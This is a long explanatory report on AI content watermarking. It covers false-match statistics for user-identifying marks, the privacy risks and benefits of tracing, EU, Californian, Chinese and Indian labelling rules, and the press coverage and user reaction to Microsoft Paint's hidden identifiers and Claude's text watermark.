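Text has also become easier to trace. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* reports recovering a 20-bit message from 200 tokens of text in 97.6% of cases, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million accounts its own number, so an email of ordinary length could carry a watermark that identifies the user.

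### How often an innocent user would match

The Duke decoder returns 64 bits from any picture, including a holiday photograph with no mark. Those bits could resemble somebody's string by accident. To estimate how often, suppose that each bit read from an unmarked picture is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the bits are independent of one another. The number of possible strings that differ from a given user's string in at most six places is

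C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,6) = 83,278,001

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of 64. There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Dividing the first number by the second gives a probability of about 4.5 in a trillion that an unmarked picture matches that user.

With a million users, the probability that an unmarked picture matches at least one of them is about a million times higher, or 4.5 in a million. A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures should expect about 4,500 false matches.

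The result depends heavily on how many mismatches the company allows. For edited pictures, Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 90% to 85%, which allows nine mismatches instead of six.

| Search | Six mismatches allowed | Nine mismatches allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, one account | 4.5 in a trillion | 1.8 in a billion |
| One picture, a million accounts | 4.5 in a million | 1.8 in a thousand |
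| A billion pictures, a million accounts | About 4,500 false matches | About 1.8 million false matches |

The same match is therefore much stronger evidence when police already suspect one account than when a platform has scanned everything its users upload.

Allowing only three mismatches would reduce the 4,500 false matches to about two, but the company would miss more marked pictures. If each bit has a 90% chance of being read correctly after editing, the company would trace 54% of marked pictures if it allowed six mismatches, but only 11% if it allowed three.

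Decoders don't always produce independent, evenly balanced bits. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their decoder read from unmarked pictures were "correlated and highly biased", and had to add a step to correct this. With 100 million users and fair bits, the probability of a false match is about 0.045% per picture. If each bit can lean towards 0 or 1 by up to five percentage points, Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 6%.

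That limit assumes the worst case, in which the bias favours every user's string. If the company chose the strings at random, a bias could concentrate false matches on a few people, but it would not change the expected number. A user whose string resembled what the decoder usually reads from unmarked pictures could be falsely matched repeatedly.

Gowal and colleagues warn that very low false-positive rates calculated from such assumptions can be misleading, and measure SynthID's rate on large collections of images instead. The Duke team's 1,000 unmarked images were too few to reveal a rate of a few in a million. Song and colleagues measured false matches against a million simulated users, checking 6,000 unmarked images in each of five runs. On average, 0.05% of the images matched a user when the system required 44 of the 48 bits to agree, and 0.01% did when it required 45. The formula predicts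 0.076% and 0.007%, so the assumption worked fairly well in this case, although the measured rates correspond to only about three false matches per run at 44 bits and fewer than one at 45. Even at 0.01%, a billion unmarked images would produce 100,000 false matches.

### A correct match identifies an account, not a person

If the mark is genuine and the decoder reads it correctly, the company knows which account the mark belongs to. It may still not know who typed the prompt or who is responsible for the picture in its present form.

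A family, an office or a school class may share one login. Cohen and colleagues also consider a scammer's bot that connects through an API token, a code that lets a program use an AI model. If a small company sends all its customers' requests through one token, the mark identifies the company rather than the customer.

If a criminal uses a stolen password to generate pictures from someone else's account, every picture carries the victim's watermark. The company might be able to tell the two people apart from its login records, but only if it has kept those records.

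**Later edits.** The mark may remain in a picture after someone else alters it. Wu and colleagues caution that their mark identifies the user who requested an edit, not necessarily the picture's owner or creator. Their system marks the picture before editing it, so the mark doesn't prove that an edit took place.

**Copied marks.** Someone may be able to copy a mark from one picture to another. *MetaSeal* (2025) attributes this weakness partly to marks that stay the same whatever the picture shows. It proposes tying each mark to the picture's content and protecting it cryptographically, so a mark copied to a different picture would fail the check.

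If three people combine text from their separate accounts, Cohen and colleagues' method is designed to identify at least one of them, who may have contributed the least, without accusing anyone outside the group.

Investigators can resolve some of these doubts with other evidence, such as payment records, messages or the contents of a computer. They can use a match to decide where to look, but a match alone would be weak grounds for punishing someone.

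### Linking outputs without the key

So far, only the company or someone it trusts could trace a picture. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* whether outsiders could do something similar without the key or the detector.

The experiments used presence-only watermarks, with a separate key for each of up to 16 simulated users. The text came from Qwen2.5-14B and the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, two openly available models. All the users had the same prompts, so subject matter could not identify them.

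For each of 12 watermarks, including SynthID-Text, an insider with all the keys attributed at least 96% of outputs to the right user.

The outsider had to learn from examples, so Aremu and colleagues trained a standard classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on outputs whose source was known. They then used it to match new outputs to the 16 users. They tested this on a text watermark, KGW, and an image watermark, Tree-Ring. KGW makes the model favour about half of its vocabulary at each step, and the key and the previous token determine which half. With enough text, a classifier can learn which pairs of words are unusually common for each user.

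| | KGW text | Tree-Ring images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Correct after 4,000 examples per user | 73% | 91% |
| No watermark, or one key for everyone | Near random guessing | Near random guessing |

The last row shows that the users could be identified because of the separate keys, so it matters that Anthropic appears to use a single key for Claude.

The conditions favoured the outsider. With only 100 examples per user, accuracy on text was 11.3%, and someone who posts one AI-written item a day would need about 11 years to produce 4,000. The keys stayed the same, and nobody paraphrased the text or edited the images. In the image test, users also had marks of different shapes and sizes, which probably made the users easier to tell apart than random keys alone would have. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether outsiders could learn SynthID-Text, or watermarks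 designed to be undetectable without the key, which they expect to be harder to learn.

In another test, the outsider looked for only one of the 16 users. The classifier found all 100 of that user's texts, but also wrongly picked out 48 of 1,500 texts by the others, or 3.2%. If the user had written one in every 1,000 anonymous posts on a forum, that error rate would produce about 32 false matches for each correct one. Outsiders can therefore link outputs under some conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could monitor a large population this way.

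### How a link can expose someone without a name

People who write anonymously often rely on readers not connecting one piece with another. Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot to polish three anonymous posts. The first criticises a hospital's staffing, the second mentions caring for twins, and the third describes a flood in a particular town. Thousands of people could have written any one of them. If a watermark shows that all three share an author, a manager at the hospital may need only a staff list and some local knowledge to identify the nurse.

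One post under the nurse's real name would make identification even easier. If it carried the same mark, it would identify the nurse as the author of the other three posts, including those from years earlier, without the AI company's customer list.

A watermark that contains no identifying information can still reveal something about an author whose identity is already known. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that a public detector would let anyone scan a person's public posts to find out which subjects that person uses AI for. A scammer could use the result to choose a more convincing approach, and a rival could use it to embarrass the person.

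### The case for tracing

In the romance scam from the first section, a user-identifying mark would lead to the scammer's AI account. If several victims' messages led to the same account, police could connect cases they might otherwise investigate separately. Banning the chatbot from a messaging service would achieve little, because the scammer could move to another service.

The argument for watermarks that identify the user is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery. If someone uses an AI service to make sexual images of a child, police may find the pictures on a forum or a seized phone after the metadata is gone. A watermark that links the pictures to an account could help police find the person who made them and any child in danger. The harm is severe, and few people would argue that the maker has a right to anonymity.

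A company could also search its records of prompts, but it may have deleted them or be unable to match them to a picture. With the Duke design, the company needs only the list of users' strings, so it could delete old prompts and still trace old pictures. If companies divided the possible strings among themselves, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a mark would identify both the company and the user, so police would know which company to ask.

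It is unclear how many serious offenders such a system would catch, since they could use stolen accounts or run an AI model on their own computers. Fernandez and colleagues point out that anyone could turn off the watermark in the open-source version of Stable Diffusion by disabling one line of code. In reply to a similar objection, Cohen and colleagues argue that even a little extra work can make a bad actor's job much harder. Tracing could also still catch the many offenders who are careless.

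### The case against tracing

A user-identifying mark would be in everyone's pictures and text, not just those of suspected criminals. If a civil servant asked a chatbot to shorten an account of corruption before sending it to a newspaper, and the newspaper quoted a long enough passage, a government with access to the detector and the customer list could identify the source without searching the newspaper's office or obtaining its emails. A dissident who made a satirical picture of a president would face the same danger each time somebody reposted it.

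Access Now argues that nobody should have to reveal personal information to third parties in order to use generative AI. It wants users to choose whether their content carries a mark, and whether the mark identifies them or only the model. But a scammer would choose no mark, so a system that protected whistleblowers in this way would be much less useful to the police. Better accuracy would not settle this disagreement, because an error-free decoder would prevent false accusations but also put dissidents in more danger.

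Aremu and colleagues argue that watermarks add to the tracking AI companies can already do with their request logs, because the logs stay with the company while a watermark travels with the content. Anyone with access to the detector and the list of keys can check content from anywhere, without asking the company about each item. Their main worry is repeated use. If a company gives an agency this access for one fraud investigation and never withdraws it, the agency can keep identifying the same people's later work, which would be function creep even with no change to the watermark.

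The people who are easiest to trace may pose the least danger. A professional criminal has a reason to learn about the watermark and avoid it, while a first-time whistleblower may not know it exists.

Some designs would reduce the risk to users. Aremu and colleagues suggest giving a group of users the same key, so that a match identifies only the group, or changing each user's key regularly. They did not test either option, and changing keys does not protect users from someone who can link a user's old and new keys. A company could also mark each output with a different number, as Microsoft does, and delete the lookup record after a fixed time. Police could then trace a recent picture, but neither they nor an outsider could use the numbers to follow one person's work over several years.

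## What the laws require a mark to contain

The European Union, California, China and India now require AI companies to add machine-readable marks to at least some of what their systems generate. The EU requires only a signal that AI made or altered the content, while India requires an identifier for the system that made it. California and China also require a number, which most naturally means a different one for each item. None of the four requires the mark itself to identify the user, but none bans such marks outright.

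### The EU's Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text "in a machine-readable format" so that they are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must also be effective, interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. AI that only helps with standard editing is exempt.

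"Machine-readable" means that software can read the mark. The term sets no minimum or maximum payload, so a presence-only watermark or one carrying a 128-bit number could qualify. Article 50(2) requires only that the mark show that AI made or altered the content. It does not require the mark to identify the provider, the generation event or the user, so an origin mark is enough.

The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They could not be sure of the extension until the amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* puts the maximum fine at €15 million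 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The details are in a code of practice published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, present it as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but not as conclusive evidence of compliance.

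Companies that sign the Code generally have to mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text that people can copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The law firm Freshfields reads the Code as exempting text shorter than 200 tokens.

The Code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for voluntary ones. The table shows which contents of a mark are required and which are voluntary.

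| Information | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Whether AI generated or altered the content | Required in metadata |
| Digital signature, and a time-stamp where the system knows the time | Required in metadata |
| Name of the AI system and of the company | Encouraged |
| Time of generation or alteration | Encouraged |
| Type of edit, such as removing an object | Encouraged |
| Model identifier and version number | Optional |
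| Number unique to the item | Not listed |
| Name or account of the user | Not listed |

The Code therefore allows a unique number for each item, but neither requires nor recommends one. It discourages including information about the user, since it asks companies to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, the company must follow EU data protection law. The Code also suggests keeping this information in a separate part of the metadata, which would let a photographer, for example, delete a name from a file without deleting the record that AI had altered it.

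### How an identifier can still get in

A company that follows the Code may add a unique number anyway. The Code requires signatories to use established metadata standards where they exist. If a company chooses C2PA's standard, every record must have its own random manifest number.

The time-stamp can also identify a request in the company's log, as it might with Paint. A service that makes 500 pictures a day makes one about every three minutes on average, so a time accurate to the second would usually match only one request. At 10 million pictures a day, about 116 requests would arrive each second, and an investigator would need the prompt or the picture to tell them apart.

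The Code does not limit the watermark's payload either, but it makes a secret payload harder to justify. If a watermark contains additional information, signatories must include it in the detection results, although the Code encourages them to consider giving the public less detail than experts. A company that hid an account number in its pictures would apparently have to reveal it to at least some of the people who checked them. That would expose the practice, but it would also let those people link pictures from the same account. Data protection law might forbid the company to reveal the number, and the simplest way to satisfy both rules would then be to leave it out of the watermark.

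Whatever the watermark contains has to be durable. Under the Code, marks should withstand ordinary changes, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing a picture and scanning it again. If a company put a number in the watermark, that number could therefore still be read from a printed copy, much as a colour printer's dots can.

### Logs and detectors under the Code

The first draft of the Code required companies to keep content fingerprints or logs "where necessary", according to Freshfields. In the final version these are optional, and a company can't rely on them alone. If it does keep them, several conditions apply:

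- The log must be limited to output data, so it may hold the fingerprint of a picture but apparently not the name of the account that requested it.
- Users must have access to the logging policy and control over what the company logs and how long it keeps it.
- The company must respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources.
- It must delete logged output securely once the log has served its purpose.

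Bontcheva and colleagues add that this measure does not create a general commitment to keep prompts. These are the most detailed limits on records in any of the four sets of rules, but they apply only to logs that a company keeps to recognise its own content. A company may also keep a record of prompts and accounts for billing or preventing abuse. That record could serve equally well as a lookup record, but the Code's conditions do not cover it, so general data protection law would have to limit its use.

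If the public may see a system's output, the Code requires that they be able to check it with a detector, normally free of charge. The main exception is for detectors of watermarks in plain text. Their results may be misleading, so companies may limit them to verified experts, broadly the same groups that can ask to use Anthropic's detector. This restriction is meant to last only until better detectors are available.

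To protect people who check files, the Code tells companies to delete submitted content immediately after the check and not to use it for unrelated purposes. Companies may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse.

Police must have free, unlimited use of the detector, but the Code does not give them access to the company's customer records. To trace a number in the mark, they would still have to obtain those records, for example through a court order.

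By 2 February 2027, companies must also make it easier to find the right detector. One option is to include a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that points to the company's detector. A signpost would identify the provider, but the provider could use the same one in every picture. An earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video.

### California's unique identifier

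California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) had already extended it to large online platforms and the makers of cameras and other recording devices. Another bill, SB 1000, amended the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act previously covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California, except certain video games and, until 2029, assistive technology.

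The Act requires a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in AI images, video and audio, to the extent technically feasible. It does not require one in text. In the final text of SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the mark has to convey:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the AI system;
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content;
- "a unique identifier";
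- whether the system created or altered the content;
- from 2029, whether the system is mainly assistive technology.

The Act does not define "unique identifier" or specify what it should identify. The more natural reading is a number for the item, which would make it a generation identifier. It could in theory be a number for the AI system, but that would add little because the name and version already identify the system. The list does not require the user's name or account.

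The mark may convey this information directly or through a link to a permanent website. If the linked page also had to give the time the content was made, a company could not use one link for everything. Two harbour pictures made a minute apart would need links to different pages, so each link would identify a picture. The company would also have to keep those pages, and could record who visited them.

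The Act also requires a disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Ordinary metadata does not qualify, because a screenshot removes it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to put the identifier in the pixels or sound as well, as Microsoft does in Paint. An identifier embedded this way would be a tracking watermark, even if the company added it only to comply with a law about AI labels.

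The EU and California rules both require marks that software can read and tools to check them. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU Code's marking rules called the two sets of rules "aligned" in a statement on the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. But California also requires the identifier, whereas a company could satisfy the EU with the same watermark in every picture. A company that wants one system for both markets may well use watermarks with identifiers in Europe too.

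### What California's privacy limits cover

Providers must offer the public a free tool for checking images, video and audio. The tool must show "system provenance data", which is limited to data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. It must not show personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it. Before agreeing, that person must be warned that the information will become part of the file's permanent record and cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation.

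Until September, the Act used the term "personal provenance data". According to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the term covered personal information and unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a user, but excluded anything inside a digital signature. SB 1000 dropped the term and relies on the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy law, which is also broad because it includes information that someone could reasonably link to a person indirectly. Removing the old term may therefore have changed less than it appears to.

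Under the broad definition as written, whether a unique identifier counts as personal information seems to depend on the company's records, even if the picture and the watermark are identical. Suppose a company gives a harbour picture a random number and keeps no record of who requested the picture. Nobody can associate the number with a person, so the public tool may display it. If the company instead stores the number beside the customer's account, the number may count as personal information, and the tool would have to withhold it. Courts may read the definitions differently.

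These limits apply mainly to checking. A provider may not keep or share personal information from people who use the tool, or from content they submit, beyond what the Act strictly requires. This does not stop the provider from creating a lookup record when it generates the picture. The Act also does not forbid the provider from hiding an account number in the picture, as long as the tool does not reveal it. Strangers would not see the number, but the company could still use it to trace the customer.

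Another, possibly broader, clause bars providers from making access to their AI system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this could prevent a company from requiring an email address or phone number to open an account, which would make an identifier much harder to trace to a customer. Legislators probably did not mean to forbid ordinary registration in an act about content labels, but the wording does not limit the clause to people who use the checking tool.

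SB 1000 also removed the requirement to offer users a visible label. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels could make people assume anything without one was authentic. A provider can now comply with the Act using only hidden marks, so users may not know that their pictures carry an identifier unless they run the tool or the company tells them.

### China's content number

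China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services must add visible or audible labels in many cases, and must also put an "implicit" label in the file's metadata.

Article 5 requires the implicit label to state that the content is AI-generated and to include the provider's name or code and a content number. It encourages providers to add watermarks but does not require them. The required label is therefore easier to remove than California's disclosure is meant to be, although the Measures prohibit maliciously deleting or altering labels.

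A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the metadata fields. For a harbour picture, the generator would enter a 1 in the Label field to show that the picture is AI-generated, its own name or code in ContentProducer, and the picture's number in ProduceID. The number identifies the content, so it works as a generation identifier. Like the manifest number in a Content Credential, it is in the metadata and is not itself a hidden watermark.

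If the customer posts the picture on a social network, the network must check the metadata and tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. The network also adds its own name or code and a second number. The file may then have one number that the generator can look up and another that leads to a post on the network. Someone trying to trace the picture could ask either company, and the network may know who posted it even if the generator has deleted its records.

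None of these fields contains a user's name or account, but other Chinese rules make it easier to link them to a user. Regulations on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, came into force in January 2023. They require services to verify users' real identities, for instance by phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. They also require providers to keep logs in accordance with other laws.

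Under the labelling Measures, a provider may give a user a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The implicit label stays in the file, and the provider must keep a log, including information about who received the copy, for at least six months.

The Measures set no special limits on who may use content numbers for tracing and leave personal data to China's general laws. They also do not require a public detector, but anyone with software that displays metadata can read an intact label.

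### India's identifier for the tool

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. They do not cover text on its own or routine editing done in good faith.

Services that let people make such content must add a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. They must also, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or record provenance by another technical method. The provenance record must include a unique identifier for the service's "computer resource" that created or altered the content. Services may not let users remove or hide the label, the metadata or the identifier.

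Unlike California, India specifies what its unique identifier must identify, which is a computer resource. A service could put the same number in every picture from one image generator, since the number would distinguish that generator from all others. Such a number would be an origin mark. But "computer resource" is a broad term in Indian law that covers networks, single computers, databases and software. A service could assign a separate identifier to each of its servers, or add further digits for each request. The rules do not require or prohibit either practice.

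Making the number "permanent" preserves the record that AI made the picture, if the number identifies only the generator. But if the service adds an account number to it, the same rule would also prevent the customer from removing the account number.

India does not require the marks to identify the customer, but its rules provide other ways to do so. Services must warn users that, if they break the rules, the service may disclose their identity to a victim where the law allows it. The older rules require intermediaries that register users to keep the registration details for 180 days after an account closes. Intermediaries must also give authorised government agencies information within 72 hours of a lawful order. These provisions do not require a table linking each picture to an account, but if a service has one, the authorities may be able to demand its contents.

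India requires large social media platforms to ask users to declare whether content is AI-generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and label AI-generated content. It does not require a public tool for reading the marks. Like China, it leaves the protection of personal data mainly to general law.

### What the wording leaves to companies

"Machine-readable" leaves a company free to choose any payload, including none. "Unique identifier" narrows the choice but still allows very different designs. Suppose a company wants to number its harbour pictures so that no two have the same number. It could use any of these:

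- **A random number.** Outsiders learn nothing from it, and the company needs a lookup record to trace it.
- **A running count.** Number 5,001 came after number 5,000. Anyone with both pictures can tell which came first, though not who made them.
- **An account number followed by a count.** Pictures 88213-0007 and 88213-0008 have different numbers, but anyone can see that they came from the same account.
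- **An encrypted account number.** The company combines a 30-bit account number with 98 random bits and encrypts the result. To anyone else, it looks like an ordinary random 128-bit number, and every picture has a different one.

With the last design, the company can decrypt the number and read the account from it, even if it has deleted every prompt and keeps no table of pictures. Neither an outsider comparing pictures nor someone using California's public tool could tell the encrypted number from a random one.

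All four numbers are unique, so a law that requires only uniqueness permits any of them. Privacy rules may exclude some. The account number followed by a count would probably be personal information in California, so the tool could not display it, and it would be hard to reconcile with the EU Code's advice on metadata. A company legally required to add a content number is not similarly required to choose the random version and delete the records.

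A rule could reduce this freedom by requiring the number to be random and independent of the account, but it would also need to limit lookup records. The EU Code comes closest to such a limit by restricting logs, but it does not require a number. California and China, which do require one, have no comparable limit on recording who requested the item.

### The four sets of rules compared

The EU column combines Article 50(2) with the voluntary Code. The rows on users and records cover the marking rules unless the table lists another law.

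| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026; current version 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Realistic images, audio and video |
| Must show AI involvement? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a visible or spoken label |
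| Must name the provider? | No; the Code encourages it | Yes | Yes, by name or code | Must identify the provider's system |
| Must number the generation event? | No, but allowed | Unique identifier required, but not defined | Yes, with a content number | No; the identifier is for the system |
| Must identify the user? | No; the Code discourages private information | No | No | No |
| Must the company keep records? | No; logs are optional and limited | No lookup record required | Recipient logs for six months if the visible label is left off; other laws require further logs | No log of identifiers; older rules cover registration details |
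| Who can read the mark? | The public; experts only for some text watermarks | The public, through a free tool | Anyone who can read the metadata; platforms must check it | No public tool required; large platforms must check users' declarations |
| Protection of personal data | Data protection law, plus the Code's limits on logs and detectors | Limits on what the tool shows and what providers keep from checks | General law | General law |

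## What marks are called and how the public reacts

Most people learn about marks from headlines, settings menus and company announcements rather than from the EU's Code of Practice or California's AI Transparency Act. In those sources, "watermark" may mean a visible logo, a signal that shows only that AI was involved, or a number that could be traced to an account. Two hidden marks made the news in August 2026. Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark on 10 August, and Li published the analysis of Microsoft Paint and Photos on 21 August. Of the two, Claude's mark reportedly led people to cancel subscriptions, even though it apparently carries no number.

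### One Microsoft finding, several descriptions

Li found that Paint and Photos hide a number in AI images, and that a Microsoft server issues the number when it checks the prompt. Li's title calls this number a "server-issued GUID". News sites and forums described the finding in words that imply very different risks.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the marks were "merely" there to identify AI images. Office Watch put "Personal ID Tag" in its headline. On the security forum MalwareTips, nicolaasjan described the watermarks as "linked to user IDs" in a thread title. Pixel Magazine, a Portuguese news site, told readers in *Microsoft liga marcas de água de IA no Windows* (2026) that the identifier was linked to them ("ligado a ti"). Bada (2026) told French readers in *À quoi sert le code caché que Paint glisse dans chaque image* that it was linked to the request. CyberInsider called it a "server-issued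 identifier".

| Description | Used by | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only a way to identify AI images | Tom's Hardware | Too weak, since one signal shared by every picture would do that |
| An identifier issued by a server | CyberInsider | Accurate |
| An identifier linked to the request | Bada | Accurate, and says what the number identifies |
| Linked to user IDs, or to the user | nicolaasjan, Pixel Magazine | Unproven, since it depends on records that only Microsoft can see |
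| A personal ID tag | Office Watch | Misleading, since the number changes with each request and belongs to no one person |

The boldest claims are mostly in the headlines. The news report under nicolaasjan's title says only that Microsoft could "in theory" identify users, if it links prompts to the people who sent them. Office Watch writes, well below its own headline, that Microsoft could "in principle" match a picture to an account. Anyone who read only the headlines would think that Li had seen records connecting the numbers to users.

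The mild description can also mislead. Several readers who commented on the Tom's Hardware article welcomed marks on AI images, and two of them objected instead to Paint sending their prompts to Microsoft. One reader thought marking should perhaps be legally required, provided the mark held no "unique user identifiable information". Whether Paint's mark meets that condition depends on Microsoft's records, but the article had described the mark as only for identifying AI images. These few comments can't show what most readers thought, but they do show that some people approved of an origin mark in response to a story about a tracking watermark.

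The full title of Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 now watermarks your AI content*, which covers a different Microsoft feature, includes a joke about "metadata tracking". The article describes a visible or audible notice in AI video and audio that workplace administrators have to switch on. Microsoft's metadata may raise separate privacy questions, but the notice is a label and contains no hidden number.

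### How a GUID became a GDID

Some reports even confused the number in the pictures with a permanent identifier for the user's computer. The two have similar abbreviations, and the computer identifier had been in the news a month earlier.

In July 2026, US prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old accused of belonging to the hacking group Scattered Spider. The case concerns a break-in at a luxury jewellery retailer in May 2025 and an $8 million ransom demand, according to Windows Latest's *What is GDID, the Windows device fingerprint* (2026). Stokes allegedly used a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. tbreak's *Your Windows PC has a secret ID number* explains that after a court order, Microsoft gave investigators records linking one Global Device Identifier (GDID) to activity in the attack. The records included the precise time of a visit to a particular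 sign-up page.

A Microsoft representative described the GDID in the complaint as a "persistent, device-level identifier" for one installation of Windows. According to lokamoka820's *Microsoft Confirms Windows GDID Device Identifier That Cannot Be Disabled*, Windows creates the GDID during setup with a Microsoft account and keeps it through updates.

On 26 August, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported Li's finding in *曝微软Win11画图/照片向AI生图嵌入128位隐藏标识符* (2026). An editor's note said that "GUID" had first emerged in July, in the case against the 19-year-old hacker, then explained what a GDID was. The report added that Microsoft's server seemed to assign identifiers of this kind to prompts. An English-language page, 0dev's *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Hidden 128-Bit Device Identifiers in AI Images*, made the error explicit by saying that Paint and Photos embed the GDID, which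 links a picture to a particular installation of Windows 11. Tom's Hardware had warned its readers not to confuse the two identifiers.

| | Number in Paint's pictures | GDID |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One request | One installation of Windows |
| When it changes | With every request | It persists, even through updates |
| What two pictures from one computer would contain | Two different numbers | The same number twice, if Paint used it |

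GUID is only the name of a number format, and numbers in the same format can identify different things, just as a phone number and an order number might both have ten digits.

As the last row of the table suggests, someone could make two pictures on one computer and compare the watermark entries in their Content Credentials, which can be read without a watermark detector. If the numbers in those entries differ, they are not a device identifier.

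The mistake matters most to someone who posts pictures both anonymously and under their own name. If the pixels contained a GDID, anyone able to read the mark could match the two sets of pictures without Microsoft's help. A stranger can't match them this way when the mark contains a new number for each request.

Microsoft itself might still be able to trace a picture to a computer through its own records. The Stokes case shows that it keeps some device records and will hand them over under a court order, but the case did not involve a watermark.

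### How many people left Claude?

The figures are small behind reports that suggest a mass departure, such as Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026). Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) traces them to a Business Insider article of 14 August. Business Insider found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled, and spoke to four of them, some of whom showed confirmation of the cancellation. One had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month.

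Anthropic told Business Insider that overall cancellations had not risen since the announcement. The company published no numbers, has an interest in appearing unharmed, and was describing only a few days. Still, nothing in the reports contradicts the claim. A few dozen people could leave without noticeably changing a large service's normal turnover.

Posts on X are also a poor measure of how many people cancelled. John Ennis, who writes there about mathematics and AI, shared a screenshot of a cancelled subscription and joked that leaving would be bad for engagement, because "Claude complaint posts always do well". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies. Some of those leaving that week also blamed an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief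 executive. Measuring the watermark's effect would require Anthropic to publish its cancellation rates before and after 10 August and the reasons people gave.

### Fear of being judged

The customers who spoke to Business Insider used Claude for work such as coding, research, editing and translation. According to Subscription Insider, some worried that clients, employers or institutions would object if they could detect its use. Gizmodo reports that some users admitted they did not want to be found out by clients or teachers who expected human work.

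Others feared being unfairly blamed for legitimate use. Ubergizmo mentions software engineers who thought that having Claude check their code could raise doubts about who wrote it. Code is hard to mark because it leaves Claude few free choices, so they may have less to fear than most. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a communications team that writes its own press release and asks Claude to tidy or translate it. Translating is riskier than tidying because Claude chooses every word of a translation.

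In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat, but worries about people who used AI reasonably and were accused of cheating. Masnick uses AI to review and edit articles rather than to write them, and mentions a scale that grades AI use from one to five. A watermark detector does not grade AI use, and readers who are hostile to any use of AI may not ask what the AI did.

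In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter, who heads an American standards body for information services, lists the software behind a single blog post, including speech recognition, Word's automatic corrections, a Google search summary, and Claude for checking facts and criticising the draft. Carpenter does not regard any of this as AI writing the post, but an author asked whether AI was involved would have to answer yes.

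Anthropic accepts that a detected mark does not prove authorship. That may not help a freelancer whose client has banned AI, because the client can end the contract without deciding who wrote what.

### Fear of being identified

Carpenter also says text watermarks could enable surveillance. If a watermark could be linked to a particular use of Claude, authorities could demand Anthropic's records and find the user. Carpenter accepts that nothing indicates Anthropic is linking watermarks to individual uses, but sees no technical reason why it couldn't.

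Anthropic's statement that the mark carries no identifying information addresses the fear of being traced, as long as every account shares the same key. It doesn't help students or consultants who fear being judged for using AI, because they submit their work under their own names. A whistleblower, by contrast, might not mind a newspaper learning that Claude had shortened a document if nobody could trace it to its source.

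This difference may explain why the less traceable mark drew more reported protest. Many Claude subscribers sell or submit their writing, so an origin mark can affect their income or grades. Paint's number matters mainly to people who want to stay anonymous, and probably few of them use Paint to make their pictures. Claude users could also protest by canceling their subscriptions, and reporters could count the cancellations.

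### Objections to altered word choice

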